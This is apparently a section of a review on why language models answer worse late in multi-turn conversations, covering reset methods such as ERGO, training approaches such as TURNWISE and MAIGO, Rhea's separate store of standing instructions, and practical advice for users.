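Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, use a jump in the model's uncertainty as a sign that a conversation has gone wrong. Their program calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities $P_i$ at each token $i$:

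$$H_i = -\sum_v P_i(v)\,\ln P_i(v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and 0.69 if two tokens split it evenly. The program averages the entropy over a whole reply and compares it with the average for the previous reply. If the rise exceeds a threshold, the model rewrites all the user's messages as a single prompt and answers that prompt in a fresh conversation, which then replaces the old one. Each reset requires two extra model calls. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, and OpenAI's interface gave the team probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens.

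GPT-4o averaged 75.6 on sharded tasks with ERGO, compared with 51.4 without it and 79.2 when it received each task whole. ERGO reset GPT-4o only about once every 51 shards, and a task has about six shards, so at most one task in eight would have had a reset. Even if every reset had turned a score of 0 into 100, the average would have risen by only about 12 points, half of the reported gain. Khalid and colleagues took the scores without ERGO from an earlier study by Laban and colleagues, so differences between the two experiments probably explain part of the gain.

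Their comparison of different reset schedules is more informative because they ran the schedules themselves. For function calls by Llama 3.1 8B, ERGO's resets when the model was uncertain raised accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for resets every five shards and 4.5 for random resets. ERGO also used the fewest resets. However, the test had only 50 tasks, so ERGO's lead over the fixed schedule is about two tasks. In a separate replication, *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* found that ERGO raised scores on all four kinds of hard sharded task, including from 16% to 44% on code.

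ERGO rewrites only the user's messages, so, like deleting the replies, it is weak on turns that refer back to them. The periodic clearing that Wan and colleagues tested at least keeps the last round. *SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) keeps every turn and labels earlier ones with relevance scores. This labelling beat an ordinary sharded conversation in all nine tested combinations of model and task, although the scores don't measure whether a turn is correct.

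### Training on longer conversations

Training takes more compute at the start but adds none to each reply. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how much worse models answer a question late in a conversation. They took single questions from an existing benchmark and put up to seven related questions, with answers, before each one. The last question still made sense alone, so any loss of quality came from the conversation. GPT-4.1 judged whether the model's reply was better than GPT-4's reply to the question alone. The model won less often as the conversation got longer.

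In a second test, the judge compared a model's reply in the conversation with the same model's answer to the question alone. A win rate of 50% would mean that the conversation did no harm. The reply in the conversation won 40.2% of comparisons for GPT-5 Chat, 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 53.2% for Qwen3 8B.

The team then generated multi-turn training data. They took real prompts and had GPT-4.1 write paraphrases or related questions to go before them. They also had models play both sides of a conversation. Adding these conversations to the preference training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, gave these win rates against GPT-4:

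| Preference training data | Question alone | Question in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn data only | 42.8% | 37.4% |
| With 10,000 conversations built from prompts | 43.8% | 39.1% |
| With 20,000 conversations of both kinds | 44.7% | 43.4% |

The gap shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3. The new data raised the win rate at every conversation length and slowed its decline over turns, while scores on tests of instruction following and general knowledge barely changed. Training the model to imitate 10,000 such conversations directly worked less well overall. It nearly closed a gap of 13.9 points, but the instruction-following score fell from 81.3 to 76.7 and the knowledge score from 66.7 to 61.4.

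GPT-4 wrote all the earlier replies in this benchmark, so the results show that training can help a model answer well after a long, mostly sound conversation, but not that training stops a model from building on its own mistakes.

### Training on cleaned histories

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, trained models on conversations that contained their own mistakes. The model works through a sharded task and replies at every turn. A slowly updated copy of the same model then calculates how likely each token of a reply would have been if the earlier replies were missing. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's:

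$$p_{\text{model}}(a_t \mid u_1, a_1, \dots, u_t) \;\longrightarrow\; p_{\text{copy}}(a_t \mid u_1, u_2, \dots, u_t)$$

The model thus learns to answer roughly as it would if its old replies were not in the context. For the final answer, the copy also receives the whole task in one message. The method doesn't require the correct answers.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on sharded tasks:

| Task | Before training | After training |
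|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 17.8% | 46.8% |
| Database queries | 42.2% | 50.0% |
| Maths | 70.5% | 82.5% |
| Code | 80.6% | 85.2% |
| Average | 52.8% | 66.1% |

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) uses the model's answers to whole tasks to guide the rewards in reinforcement learning. This method reached an average of 57.6%, compared with 55.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning with the same number of training steps. The average on whole tasks fell only slightly, from 79.3% to 78.6%.

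Much of this benefit is available without training. When Zheng and colleagues deleted the untrained model's earlier replies just before its final answer, accuracy on function calls rose from 17% to 54%, more than training achieved. Training does let the replies stay in the context for users who want to refer to them. But the training conversations were all sharded tasks, in which the copy never needed the old replies. A model trained this way could learn to ignore a draft that the user wants it to revise, and the team didn't test for that. The main results also required about 6,400 examples for each type of task, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters.

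Reinforcement learning over whole conversations can work better if the model also learns to keep notes. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained two small Qwen models to replace the history with notes of up to 256 tokens and rewrite them after each new piece of the problem. The only reward was for a correct final answer. On school maths problems, the larger model's accuracy with notes rose from 37.0% to 87.7%. The models trained with notes also beat models trained on full histories by 15 to 36 points when both were tested with the full history, so they had learned more than how to work from a short input. The task was easier than an ordinary chat in one respect, because the program repeated the question at every turn.

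### Keeping instructions apart from the dialogue

A program that selects old turns by relevance can easily drop a standing instruction. If the user asks about sport, a search for related text won't find "Begin every reply with the letter O." *Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore stores such instructions separately. Keyword rules and a small language model pick them out, and the program puts their exact words at the start of every context.

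For the rest of the conversation, Rhea compresses each old reply into eight lists of numbers and compares them with the new message. The model then receives the full text of the most relevant turns. For moderately relevant turns, it receives the user's words and the compressed reply. Rhea leaves out the other turns.

GPT-4 rated out of 10 how well a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model followed standing instructions. The original model scored 5.76, and the model with Rhea scored 8.18. Discarding every old reply but keeping the instructions gave 7.89, so most of the benefit doesn't require Rhea's compression. Without its separate store of instructions, Rhea scored only 1.95, because its relevance search had discarded the instructions. The memory filters that Pulipaka and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

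Rhea raised the overall quality rating from 6.32 to 7.36 in conversations of about 60 turns, while replies took 6.5% longer. It made no real difference in two-turn conversations. Developers have to train both the compression and the model that uses it, so they can't add Rhea to a closed model.

The evidence comes from one fairly old base model and one judge, and some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Hong and colleagues say they tested the instruction detector on 100 instructions and 100 ordinary messages. It found 89% of the instructions, and 62% of the messages it flagged were instructions. On that test set, those rates imply an accuracy of about 67%, but the paper reports 94%.

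Rhea keeps the instruction at the start of the context, whereas Leins and colleagues tested reminders that repeat it later in the conversation. Activation capping has a different purpose and doesn't store what a particular user asked for.

### What can an ordinary user do?

When a conversation has gone wrong, the best-supported option is to start a new chat with a complete statement of the task. Repeating the task in the old chat helps less. Khalid and colleagues reproduce results in which GPT-4o scored 51.4 on ordinary sharded tasks, 66.3 when the last message repeated all the earlier ones, and 79.2 when it received the whole task in a fresh conversation. Repetition recovered about half of the loss, and the old replies still in the context probably account for some of the rest.

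Rewriting the request works better than pasting in the old messages. On the 107 database tasks used to test AC3, GPT-5.4 mini scored 63.6% when given the user's messages joined together by a program and 94.4% when given the original question. Some of that gap may arise because the simulated user had garbled details of the question. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studies a system that searches documents for answers, and separates the effect of wording from that of spreading a question over several turns. Spreading the question out sometimes made up for part of the loss from poor wording, because each turn gave the system another chance to search. A user of such a system may gain more from a clearer question than from a shorter conversation.

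The new message should include any draft, code or result that the task depends on. Asking the old chat for a summary is quicker but risky, because the summaries in the AC3 experiments preserved the assistant's mistakes. A user who does this should at least compare the summary with their own messages and remove anything they never asked for. These recommendations come from experiments with simulated users, who never forget a requirement when they restate a task.

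If the mistake involved something the assistant had saved about the user, the user also needs to correct that memory or turn memory off before starting again.
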